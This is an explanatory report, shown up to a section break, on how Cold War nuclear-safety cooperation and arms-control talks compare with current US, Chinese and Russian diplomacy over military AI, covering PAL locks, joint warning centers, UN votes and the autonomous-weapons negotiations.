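The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 gave governments as strong a reason to discuss a new weapon as they have ever had. Five months later, the United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy. At its first meeting, on June 14, 1946, the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity. It would send out inspectors, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the controls worked, the United States would give up its bombs.

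Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later that the United States should destroy its bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. Each side asked the other to take the first risk. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

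Baruch and Gromyko had an urgent problem, and within eleven months of Hiroshima they had met and presented detailed proposals. But they were arguing over the whole nuclear industry, including the part inside the Soviet Union, which Joseph Stalin kept closed to foreigners. American experts had also drafted the ideas behind the Baruch Plan without Soviet scientists, whereas in 1958 scientists from both countries wrote a report together.

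### Where the time went

The table gives the same three intervals for each case as for the American and Chinese talks. The grade refers to when one side proposed the talks or made its first offer.

| Case | Grade of crisis | Proposal to first meeting | First meeting to agreed text | Agreed text to working mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Acute, two months earlier | 4 months | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
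| Test ban, from 1958 | General concern | A few months | 5 years | 11 weeks, to entry into force |
| Test ban, Moscow round only | Acute, six months earlier | 3 months | 10 days | The same 11 weeks |
| Incidents at sea | Repeated alarms | 3 years 7 months | 8 months | In force at signing |
| Reductions of 1991 | Acute, a month earlier | No meeting needed | No joint text; reply in 8 days | Months; each side acted alone |
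| Cyber commitment | General concern | Unclear | 26 months | Nearly 10 weeks |
| India and Pakistan | Disputed; last scare about a year earlier | About a year or less | 2 to 3 years | 3 years |
| Baruch Plan | General concern after Hiroshima | 5 months, from the UN resolution | Never | Never |

The delays came at different stages. For the incidents at sea, 32 of the 50 months were spent waiting for Moscow to agree to talks. A crisis can shorten that wait, and so can a leader who wants a deal. Leaders wanted a test ban at several points, but disagreement over inspection delayed it by five years. India and Pakistan's agreement was delayed three more years after they signed it, while elections and an uprising in Kashmir occupied their governments.

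A president or party leader wanted each of the quick agreements, and officials could draw on existing work, such as a draft for the hotline or Gorbachev's old proposals. The agreements covered narrow subjects and didn't require either side to let inspectors in. On the day the hotline agreement was signed, Kennedy called the hotline "a limited but practical step forward" and expressed hope for larger agreements (Kennedy, 1963).

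Those conditions help, but they don't guarantee speed. The agreement between India and Pakistan met all of them and still took six years to go from a press conference to the first lists. The American and Chinese AI dialogue met most of them in September 2026, which may be why its text took only five days. The dialogue also resembles a less encouraging precedent, the 2015 commitment, in which the same two governments quickly agreed to something that neither can check.

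### How far six cases can take the argument

The naval talks and the first test ban talks both began without an acute crisis, so rivals don't always need one to start talking. But these two cases don't show how often rivals talk without a crisis, because the agreements are famous because they succeeded. Nobody has a full list of the proposals that one government made and the other ignored, as happened to the proposal for naval talks for 32 months.

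The cases are not independent either. The United States took part in five of the six, with the Soviet Union as its rival in four. The hotline and the limited test ban both followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the historian David Winkler attributes the incidents at sea to the Soviet naval buildup that came after it. An earlier crisis can thus create both a problem and the willingness to deal with it. China appears in only one case, the one with the most disputed compliance.

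Lonergan thinks Cold War history can shed some light on AI but expects the technology to bring new difficulties. The biggest is probably that compliance is harder to observe. Sailors could see a ship that came too close, and instruments could detect an atmospheric test from another continent. An American officer has no comparable way to tell whether a Chinese officer reviewed a target proposed by software or approved it without checking. A promise of human control is therefore closer to the cyber commitment than to the naval rules. A line for reporting a runaway drone is closer to the hotline, which either side can test by sending a message and waiting for a reply.

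## Have rivals shared ways of keeping their weapons safe?

Technical talks on controlling AI would require more of rivals than a hotline does, because engineers would have to explain to a possible enemy how to keep a dangerous machine from acting without orders. The United States has shared this kind of knowledge about nuclear weapons, with mixed results, first with the Soviet Union, then with Russia and, briefly, with China.

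### Coded locks

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm the weapon without the right code, and the soldiers who guard it don't have the code until their superiors send it, so a thief or a rogue officer couldn't use the weapon. The lock lets only people with authority release the weapon, which is one part of human control, but it can't call back a missile already in flight.

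In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. Americans had a selfish reason to want these locks on Soviet weapons, because a Soviet officer acting alone could have started a nuclear war. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the early locks were simple enough to describe without compromising sensitive information about the weapons.

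China later asked for the same help. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982 as a private citizen and brought back a request for PAL technology. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that Energy Department officials refused, saying the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. That reason looks weak, because the treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to make them, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

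By 1994, Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, and his colleagues suspected that Russia might have helped China with PALs. They also thought that Chinese warheads lacked one-point safety, a design feature that prevents a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off by accident at a single point. China apparently relied on careful handling instead.

### The Russian laboratories

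American and Soviet weapons scientists first worked side by side in 1988, when each country let the other measure one of its underground nuclear tests. Hecker recalled in an interview with Los Alamos National Laboratory that he remarked to a Russian scientist at a steakhouse after one test on how well the measurements had gone. The Russian was unimpressed and thought they should be doing joint science experiments.

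They got the chance when the Soviet Union broke up. Besides the warheads that had worried George H. W. Bush, Russia and the other successor states might also have lost control of more than a million kilograms of material that could fuel bombs or reactors, and of hundreds of thousands of nuclear workers, according to Hecker (2017) in *Doomed to Cooperate*. In February 1992, two months after the breakup, the directors of Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, flew to Russia to meet their counterparts. Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996) quotes Yuli Khariton, a founder of the Soviet bomb program: "I've been waiting forty years for this."

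The scientists started with joint research in physics and moved on to security. Hecker thinks this order mattered because people who had spent their careers designing weapons against each other could build trust through experiments before they discussed how well the other side guarded its plutonium. The Americans then helped Russian institutes protect and track their nuclear material. Hecker edited *Doomed to Cooperate*, a two-volume book with accounts by scientists from both countries. The Arms Control Association's *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* calls the work an unprecedented two-decade collaboration.

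Hecker (2023), in *Epilogue*, reports no serious nuclear accident in the Russian complex, minimal loss of nuclear material, and no stolen weapon. Hecker helped to run the program, and nobody can say how many thefts would have happened without it. Still, the danger was real because Russian institutes were struggling to pay their staff in the 1990s, and the scientists reduced it without giving away either side's weapon secrets.

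Cooperation between American and Russian nuclear weapons scientists was already fading in the decade before 2014 because the two governments wanted different things from it. The US government cared most about security inside Russia's nuclear weapons complex. The Russian government came to resent being the subject of that work and preferred to cooperate on science and nuclear energy. Each treated what the other wanted as a favor to withhold. After the Ukraine crisis began in February 2014, both governments refused to authorize meetings between their weapons scientists or let them attend each other's conferences.

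This case only partly answers whether rivals need a crisis. Fear about a nuclear power's collapse brought the laboratories together in 1992, but their scientists already knew each other from measurements they had made together in calmer times.

### The Chinese laboratories

The American exchange with China's weapons scientists grew out of scientific visits that began in the 1970s, not out of an emergency. By 1994, Hecker wanted to know whether China's nuclear material was as poorly guarded as Russia's.

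Both sides were also there to learn about each other. Agnew had taken rock samples home from Lop Nur, with his hosts' permission, for Los Alamos to analyze. Three of the five Americans who visited the site in 1990 worked in intelligence analysis, and the Chinese knew it. Hecker believes the Chinese were more interested in how American laboratories trained people and did research than in any particular weapon design.

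The State Department approved a formal program in July 1994. That October, Hecker led a delegation to Mianyang, in southwestern China, where the academy that develops China's warheads is based. The Chinese scientists spoke candidly about many subjects, but they did not mention that the academy was carrying out a nuclear test that week.

His hosts hoped to cooperate on basic science and were interested in making weapons safer, but the State Department limited the program to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and safeguarding nuclear material. Officials from six parts of the US government supervised it. Joint projects began only in 1997. In June 1998, almost four years after approval, the two sides spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how cameras, locks, measuring instruments and accounts could form one system for protecting nuclear material.

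The program then collapsed over espionage. In 1995 an informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China held detailed information about the W-88, a modern American submarine warhead. In 1998 a US House committee led by Christopher Cox extended its investigation of missile and space technology to the weapons laboratories. The Cox Report, completed in classified form in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons.

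In March the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and the government fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. They persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. The judge apologized to him. Hecker ran the laboratory for most of the period in question, so he is not a neutral witness. He says that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos, but he also calls Lee's security violations egregious.

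A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage for the head of US intelligence in April 1999. It agreed that China had obtained classified weapon information through espionage and that this had probably sped up China's program. But it thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads. The panel also urged the government to assess the value of contacts between the laboratories for safety and for command and control. Hecker writes that Washington ignored this advice. American agencies discouraged further contact, and China ended its participation.

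Both governments later tried to restart the exchange. In late 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons complex, sent a letter proposing it. General Qian Shaojun, then in charge of Chinese warhead development, wanted a new letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks could get agreement in Washington that it had been legal but not that it had been beneficial. Qian would not give way, because the Cox Report had hurt him too. Many Chinese people had believed it and concluded that their own weapons scientists were thieves. The two sides never agreed on the letter.

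Civilian institutes did better. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, Americans and Chinese improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material, and in 2016 a nuclear security training center that the two countries had planned together opened near Beijing. Stanford University also did unofficial technical work with Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020, much of it on nuclear terrorism (Brandt and Hecker, 2023, *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*). In July 2026 the training center hosted an unofficial meeting of American and Chinese experts. NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that helped organize the meeting, says strategic competition has derailed official work on nuclear security.

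After the break, China's weapons scientists still worked with Russian weapons institutes, as they had since 1992. Hecker finds signs that this work continues today. The United States lost one of its few ways to learn about the Chinese program.

### Why some safety technology crosses borders

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, tries to explain this uneven record in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), which compares American decisions about the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. He argues that sharing depends on how complicated the technology is. An engineer can explain a simple lock in a conversation, but a complicated safety system depends on know-how that people pick up by working together, and the longer they do, the more each side may learn about the other's weapons. Ding argues that governments will take that risk only if their scientists already trust each other to some degree.

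The theory fits the simple PALs of the early 1960s, which took little contact to share, and the much closer work with Russia after 1992. It fits China less well. American locks had become more complicated by the 1980s, so explaining them would have revealed more, but the officials who turned Agnew down gave a legal reason. In the 1990s, politicians ended the exchange between Chinese and American scientists even though the scientists were getting along well. Trust between scientists may be necessary for sharing complicated technology, but it wasn't enough in this case.

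Four cases with the same country as the giver are limited evidence. Russia in 1992 was both friendlier to Washington and better known to American scientists, so it is hard to separate the two explanations. AI also differs from the cases Ding studied. Governments owned the nuclear laboratories and changed their weapons slowly, whereas private companies build most frontier models and replace them within months, so a safety method may be out of date before two governments have approved a meeting about it.

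### The Year 2000 center

The best example of rivals preparing for trouble came at the end of 1999. Many older computers stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared they would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Russia's missile warning system worried American officials most. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, told Congress that "Russian computer screens could go blank", according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia form Y2K nuke center* (1999). The danger was that a blank screen or a false signal would make Russian officers think an American attack had begun. Hamre did not expect the fault itself to launch missiles.

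Rivals had reason to worry about false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet satellite mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles, and a lieutenant colonel judged the warning false. In January 1995 Russian radars picked up a rocket launched from an island off Norway. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) counts this incident among the alarms that nearly led to nuclear war.

Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in Moscow in September 1998 to share warning information. The two countries then planned to put American and Russian officers in one room at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado over the New Year. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center* describes a room with clusters of desks with computers, a large video display, and a red telephone on a secure line to Russia. If a screen in Russia showed incoming missiles, officers there could call Colorado.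 A Russian officer in the room would check the American satellite data and tell them in Russian whether anyone had launched a missile.

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo, and Russia froze its military contacts with the alliance and pulled out of the project. The Americans decided to build the center anyway, as Time reported, and kept pressing Moscow to return. On September 13 Defense Secretary William Cohen and Defense Minister Igor Sergeyev signed an agreement to open it. Jamestown Foundation's *RUSSIA, UNITED STATES REACH AGREEMENT ON MISSILE EARLY WARNING CENTER* called this a small step toward repairing military ties and said Washington would pay. Officials expected the center to cost about $8 million, according to Government Executive's *U.S., Russia agree to form Y2K early warning center* (1999). The Los Angeles Times (2000) later put the cost at $4.5 million.

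The staff finished testing the center in late November, and the joint watch began on December 30, fifteen weeks after the signing. Nineteen Russian officers served alongside the Americans on New Year's Eve, and nothing went wrong. The officers saw three short-range Scud missiles that Russian forces had fired into Chechnya, but these flew less than 500 kilometers, the minimum range the center was supposed to watch for. According to Jamestown Foundation's *JOINT RUSSIAN-U.S. MILITARY EFFORT REFLECTS ONGOING TENSIONS*, the biggest surprise of the night was Yeltsin's resignation.

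A quiet night can't show whether the center would have stopped a false alarm from escalating. An obvious weakness of the center was that the Americans supplied processed data, not the raw signals from their satellites, so a suspicious Russian general could have doubted that they would display their own attack. Kozaryn (1999) reported in *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data* that Cohen also promised the Russians live information about other worrying events, such as airspace violations. That information came from the Americans too. The center could help against an honest mistake if the Russians already had some doubt about what their own screens showed.

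The project survived Kosovo, although most military contact did not. The date probably helped most, because diplomats couldn't postpone January 1 until tempers cooled, as they could a seminar. The Americans also made it easy for the Russians to come back by having the room ready and paying for it. They gave up a good deal of what they had wanted, too. They had hoped to use data from both countries' warning systems, but the Russians refused to reveal the strengths and weaknesses of theirs, and Moscow withdrew an earlier proposal to receive American officers in return.

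Unlike a summit, this deadline required a staffed, working room. Nobody knows when the first serious military AI accident will happen, so the closest substitute for such a deadline might be an exercise that both sides have to staff on a fixed day.

### The permanent center that never opened

American officials had hoped that the temporary center would lead to a permanent one in Moscow, and at first it seemed to. On June 4, 2000, Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement for a Joint Data Exchange Center, where officers from both countries would exchange information about missile launches. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) presented it as building on the temporary center's success. The White House's *Agreement on the Establishment of a Joint Warning Center* (2000) called it the first permanent joint operation involving American and Russian military personnel.

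The joint U.S.-Russian missile warning center never opened. Admiral James Ellis blamed unresolved questions about how to share costs and who would be liable if something went wrong, according to Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold*. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Global Security Implications of Joint Missile Surveillance* later described the center as "potentially pathbreaking, yet currently non-operational".

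The permanent center was more ambitious. Both countries would supply data and bear costs, and Americans would work in Russia for years, instead of Russians working in Colorado for about two weeks. Each change gave lawyers and officials something new to settle, and with no deadline, they could leave it unsettled without anyone noticing a failure. Political will was at least as strong in June 2000 as it had been nine months earlier, so the details probably mattered more than relations between the presidents.

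### Which AI safety topics could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues asked in 2025 which kinds of AI safety research are least risky to share with a rival. For each of four research areas, they considered the risk of leaks and sabotage, whether the work would make all AI systems more capable, and whether it would help the rival catch up.

| Area | What rivals might work on | How sharing could go wrong |
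|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about a data center's hardware and security; a partner hides a flaw in the checking tool |
| Protocols | Written procedures, including a common definition of an AI incident | A government bends the standard to favor its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared software and computers for safety research | A partner uses them to build stronger models |
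| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities | The test teaches a partner how to get more out of a model |

They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas. Protocols mostly contain what everyone already knows, so sharing them reveals little. Verification researchers can also limit themselves to claims that don't expose how a model works. They suggest guarding against hidden flaws by developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find weaknesses.

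Sharing evaluation methods can help a rival improve its models, even though testing a model doesn't change it. A tester has to find out the most a model can do, and the techniques for that are useful to everyone. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some models. If an American evaluator had shared that technique with a rival as a safety method, the rival would have gained a better model.

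The paper uses examples and does not measure how much information any exchange would leak. It also does not assess how much each kind of cooperation would help. The safest topics to discuss may be safe because discussing them would change little.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws more cautious advice from the history of PALs. It suggests that Washington may be better off avoiding technical cooperation with Beijing and sticking to risk management protocols and incident reporting. It also notes that specialists who already knew each other made the nuclear cooperation possible, and that later cooperation on AI may depend on engagement now. These two pieces of advice conflict, because engineers who are allowed to discuss only procedures will learn little about whether they can trust each other on anything harder. Sheehan's 2026 proposal to weigh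 how much a method improves safety against how much it improves capability leaves more room for technical talks.

Incident reporting is the easiest place to start. Two militaries could agree on what counts as an incident, which facts a warning should contain and how to confirm receipt, and none of this would help either one win a battle. The Year 2000 center handled this kind of communication without changing either country's warning systems.

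Methods that make a weapon more reliable are harder to share. Software that recognizes a school in a satellite image would save lives, but it would also help an army find its real targets faster. Sharing a fail-safe device can also show a rival how to stop the weapon. Suppose that American drones stop attacking and return home whenever they lose their radio link. If China learned this, its engineers could copy the precaution, but its commanders would also know that they could send the drones away by jamming the link.

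Even a PAL has some military value, since a government that trusts its locks may feel able to spread its weapons more widely or keep more of them ready to fire. The locks were still worth sharing because they reduced a danger that was much larger than this military value.

The closest modern equivalent might be a coded lock for AI weapons, which would keep a drone from attacking until an authorized officer entered a code. The principle is simple and the cryptography is public, so explaining it would reveal little. The lock would help against a drone that chose a target on its own, but it would not have helped at Minab if, as Petraeus believes, a person made the final decision. Officers almost never release nuclear weapons, so they would notice a request for the code, but an officer who had to enter a code for each of a thousand targets in a day would soon stop checking the targets.

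## How willing are Russia and other states to discuss military AI?

Almost every government will attend meetings about military AI, but far fewer will sign anything there. The United States backed the early international texts but turned against them in 2025. China has signed one summit statement since 2023 and did not sign the next two. Russia attends the UN talks but has opposed nearly every proposal there that could lead to new rules on weapons.

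### The American declaration

In February 2023 the US State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and invited other countries to join. It says militaries should test their AI systems, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. It isn't legally binding, and nobody checks whether members follow it.

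The first version of the declaration also asked states to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons. The State Department left that passage out when it relaunched the declaration in November 2023. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, many of them American allies, but China and Russia had not.

The declaration still formally exists. UN Secretary-General António Guterres listed it among current initiatives in a June 2025 report, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). But there is little public sign that the Trump administration is recruiting new members. Even at its strongest, the declaration did little to bring rivals together, though it helped friendly militaries compare their practices.

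### Three summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. The figures below are the number of governments that attended, and the first row is approximate.

| Summit | Attended | Endorsed | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 80 | 60 | Yes | Yes | Not invited |
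| Seoul, September 2024 | 96 | 61 | Yes | No | Not invited |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 35 | No | No | No |

The Hague statement was a short, general call for responsible use, so it was easy to sign. The Seoul text was more specific and said that humans should stay in control of decisions on nuclear weapons. China sent a delegation to Seoul but did not endorse the text. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted much the same principle in a meeting with Biden, so Beijing can't have refused in Seoul simply because it objected to the idea. China may not have wanted to take its rules from a summit run by American allies, or may have preferred to make the promise directly to Washington.

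The United States had a new administration by the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, which the organizers had postponed from September 2025. Reuters reported that tension between the United States and its European allies made some delegations hesitate to sign. Endorsements fell by more than 40% after the Seoul summit, but attendance fell by about a tenth, so most governments were still willing to come and listen.

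Russia's absence from the first two summits says little about its own wishes, because the hosts left it out after it invaded Ukraine.

### Votes at the United Nations

Every member of the UN General Assembly has one vote, and the Assembly's resolutions on these subjects are not binding. It first took up military AI in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. That year's resolution asked Secretary-General Guterres to collect governments' views. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, 165 states voted for it, Russia and North Korea voted against it, and six states abstained, according to the United Nations.

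Only 31 member states then sent Guterres their views on military AI, while 73 had answered a similar request about autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues suggest that governments have better-developed positions on autonomous weapons. If so, many of the states that voted to discuss military AI had not yet developed much of a position on it.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on three resolutions. The totals are listed as votes for, votes against and abstentions, and come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

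| Resolution | Total | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | 167–5–5 | No | Yes | No |
| AI in nuclear command and control | 118–9–44 | No | Did not vote no | No |
| Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | No | Abstained | No |

The United States voted for the 2024 resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons but opposed the new resolution on military AI. Its delegation said it feared a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). The resolution did not create such a regime. Its main practical step was to arrange three days of informal discussion in Geneva in June 2026.

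The US administration that voted against three days of UN discussions in 2025 agreed to an AI dialogue with China ten months later. It had objected to holding such talks at the UN and to where they might lead. The 2025 vote alone was therefore a poor guide to Washington's willingness to talk in 2026.

The vote on the nuclear resolution is even harder to interpret. The resolution demanded human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons and carry messages to and from them. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, although all three had publicly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear use. The resolution goes further than that promise because it covers whole communications systems, not only the decision to fire. It also refers to the "total elimination" of nuclear weapons, which may have put off states that intend to keep theirs. So the vote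 doesn't show that these governments want machines to launch nuclear weapons.

Support for the yearly resolution on autonomous weapons has barely changed since the first one in 2023. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported 161 votes in favor in committee in 2024, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* put support at 163 states in autumn 2026. Most of these states have few autonomous weapons to give up, so voting yes requires little of them. The opponents include states with a great deal to lose, and the United States, which has the world's most powerful military, joined them after 2024.

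### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without further human action. Governments have discussed such weapons since May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and mines. Its 128 members, including the United States, China and Russia, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

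A group of government experts took over the work in 2017. By 2019 they had agreed that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because a machine can't be held to account. From 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft after each round of talks. Bruun and colleagues describe the disputes over its wording, and the outcome of several would determine which weapons a treaty covers.

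China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted the text to cover only "lethal" systems. Most states wanted to drop the word, since it might exempt a weapon that injures people or destroys buildings. India, Japan and Singapore would count a weapon as autonomous only if it identifies possible targets, selects one and attacks it. Others, including Britain and New Zealand, said that selecting a target includes identifying it. Under the narrower definition, a government might argue that a drone choosing from a list of targets compiled by people falls outside the rules.

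The chair proposed "context-appropriate human control and judgment", and most states accepted the phrase, which allows a ship's missile defenses more freedom than a drone over a city. Austria and Pakistan said that the laws of war already require such control. The United States called it useful guidance but not a legal duty. India and Israel worried that it might apply at every stage, from design to use. These diplomats have worked for years on what human control should mean, a question Bessent left open in November 2026 when he said that humans should be "involved".

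More governments gradually became ready to negotiate. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that wanted to start negotiating from the chair's draft. A year later, more than 70 states did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On September 5, 2026, after twelve years of talks, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

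Members then met in Geneva from November 16 for a review conference, held every five years, to decide what to do next. A clear majority wanted to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that works on the laws of war, followed the drafting. The stages below come from Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

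| When | What the draft would have had states do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument with prohibitions, its legal force undecided |
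| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no reference to prohibitions |

The last version passed on November 21. The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and members will then decide whether it should bind them. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, calling the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

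The Swiss have a point, because the experts previously had to prepare only elements of an instrument and must now write one. But the critics are right that the conference created no rule that any army has to follow. The same states can also block the next step.

On Friday of that week, Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement while American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on the same subject. The two positions are consistent if Washington accepts human involvement only as a policy it can interpret for itself, not as a law that others can interpret.

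### What Russia wants

Russia argues that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons, so no new treaty is necessary. According to Jurist, it also cited its earlier paper saying that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests. Russian diplomats have long called the CCW group the right place to discuss the subject and have objected to resolutions that might move it elsewhere. This argument is less persuasive because Russia does not let the group negotiate. In November its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept negotiations of any kind.

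The war in Ukraine gives Russia a reason to avoid limits on military AI, since both armies are racing to build drones that can keep attacking after losing their radio link. But the war can't fully explain Russia's position. India, which was not at war, joined Russia in voting against a 2023 resolution that leaned toward a treaty, and Ukraine co-sponsored the 2025 resolution on military AI while fighting the same war. Ukraine also depends on European governments that support such resolutions, so its co-sponsorship doesn't reflect goodwill alone.

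Russia is keen to discuss civilian AI at the UN. In November 2026 it won a committee vote on a resolution about AI and development by 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov told Russian state media that the resolution's supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of certain countries and corporations. The resolution leaves out military uses. Russia thus presents civilian AI, where American companies lead, as a subject for all nations, but treats military AI as a matter of national defense because rules might restrict its army.

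As of December 6, 2026, the United States and Russia have no publicly known channel devoted to AI. They could raise the subject in other talks. In February 2026 they agreed to resume high-level military contacts after a break of more than four years, and the Shenzhen declaration included a promise of talks on nuclear risks. AI does not appear in the published accounts of either plan. The two countries could use the old hotline to warn each other about a malfunctioning AI system, but only after an accident.

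### China's words and China's votes

China has written more about military AI than Russia has, and in friendlier terms. Its best-known text is the position paper it submitted to the CCW's previous review conference in December 2021. The paper warned about miscalculation and called on states to keep weapon systems under human control, make military AI safer, and not use it to seek absolute military superiority. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asked all countries, especially major powers, to be prudent and responsible with military AI.

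In 2018 China said that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them, but it defined such weapons very narrowly. They would have to kill, act without any human involvement from start to finish, be impossible to stop, strike indiscriminately and learn to exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want a weapon like that. An army could accept China's ban and keep nearly every autonomous weapon now in development, because most of them can be switched off.

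China's votes have been similarly cautious. It abstained on autonomous weapons in 2023, according to the United Nations, and again in 2025. But it voted for the 2025 resolution on military AI, which the United States opposed, and neither Jurist nor Løvold names it among the states that weakened the November mandate. China supports broad discussion more consistently than the United States does, but becomes reluctant when a text might lead to limits on particular weapons.

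Beijing also uses these forums to oppose restrictions on technology. On December 4, 2026, Chinese state media reported that the Assembly had again passed China's resolution on the peaceful use of technology, and that the Foreign Ministry had condemned "barriers" in science and technology. The ministry was clearly referring to American export controls, which China also raised in the Geneva talks of 2024.

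### Why a signature proves little

A government can sign because the text doesn't require it to give anything up. The United States endorsed the Hague and Seoul texts, which set no minimum time for reviewing a target, and by 2026 its officers in Iran were reviewing targets at a pace that left little time for judgment.

Refusal can also be a poor guide to whether a state is willing to discuss military AI. A state may refuse because it dislikes the host, the wording or the other signatories, as China's conduct in Seoul and Lima suggests. An election can also reverse a country's vote without changing what its armed forces do. The United States changed its vote from yes to no in a single year, which Bruun and colleagues attribute partly to the new administration, but also to rising tensions and the resolution's wording.

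Actions that require a government to give something up are better evidence. A government gives up time, freedom or pride when it sends serving officers as well as diplomats, changes an order to its troops or reports its own accident. None of the summits and votes required such a step, so they can show which governments object to a text but not which would keep a promise.

### Do large forums help rivals talk?

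Large international meetings let enemies talk without either having to request a meeting. A leader who would be criticized for inviting a rival can send a delegation to Geneva every year without announcing it. The best example is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The American and Soviet envoys who agreed on it in private were already in Geneva for a disarmament conference.

Such forums have also produced rules before a disaster. In 1995 the members of the CCW banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them on a large scale. The United States, China and Russia all joined the ban. It was easy to agree on because blinding lasers had limited military value and armies could keep their other lasers. Autonomous weapons are far more useful, which helps explain why the same method has worked so much worse for them.

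The case against large forums rests on what happened in Geneva in November. Powerful states join the talks because consensus lets every member block rules it dislikes. It also lets them attend for years without conceding anything, then cite the talks as proof that they take the problem seriously. Human Rights Watch accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting the consensus rule in this way. Governments can also choose whichever forum suits them. The United States preferred voluntary declarations to UN rules, then declined to sign the declaration in A Coruña, and Russia praises the CCW while blocking progress there.

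The majority could write a treaty without the objectors, either in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, or outside the UN. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and for cluster bombs in 2008. Those treaties bind the states that joined and have put some pressure on the rest, but the United States, China and Russia joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might protect many civilians and still leave the most dangerous rivals without an agreement between them.

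For those rivals, large forums are more useful for preparing an agreement than for making one. The phrase about control and judgment took years to work out, and two governments could quickly copy it into a private understanding. But a large conference can't settle who would answer the phone when a drone goes astray, because that requires names, procedures and frank answers that no military will give in front of 126 other countries.

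## How does secrecy slow talks on AI?

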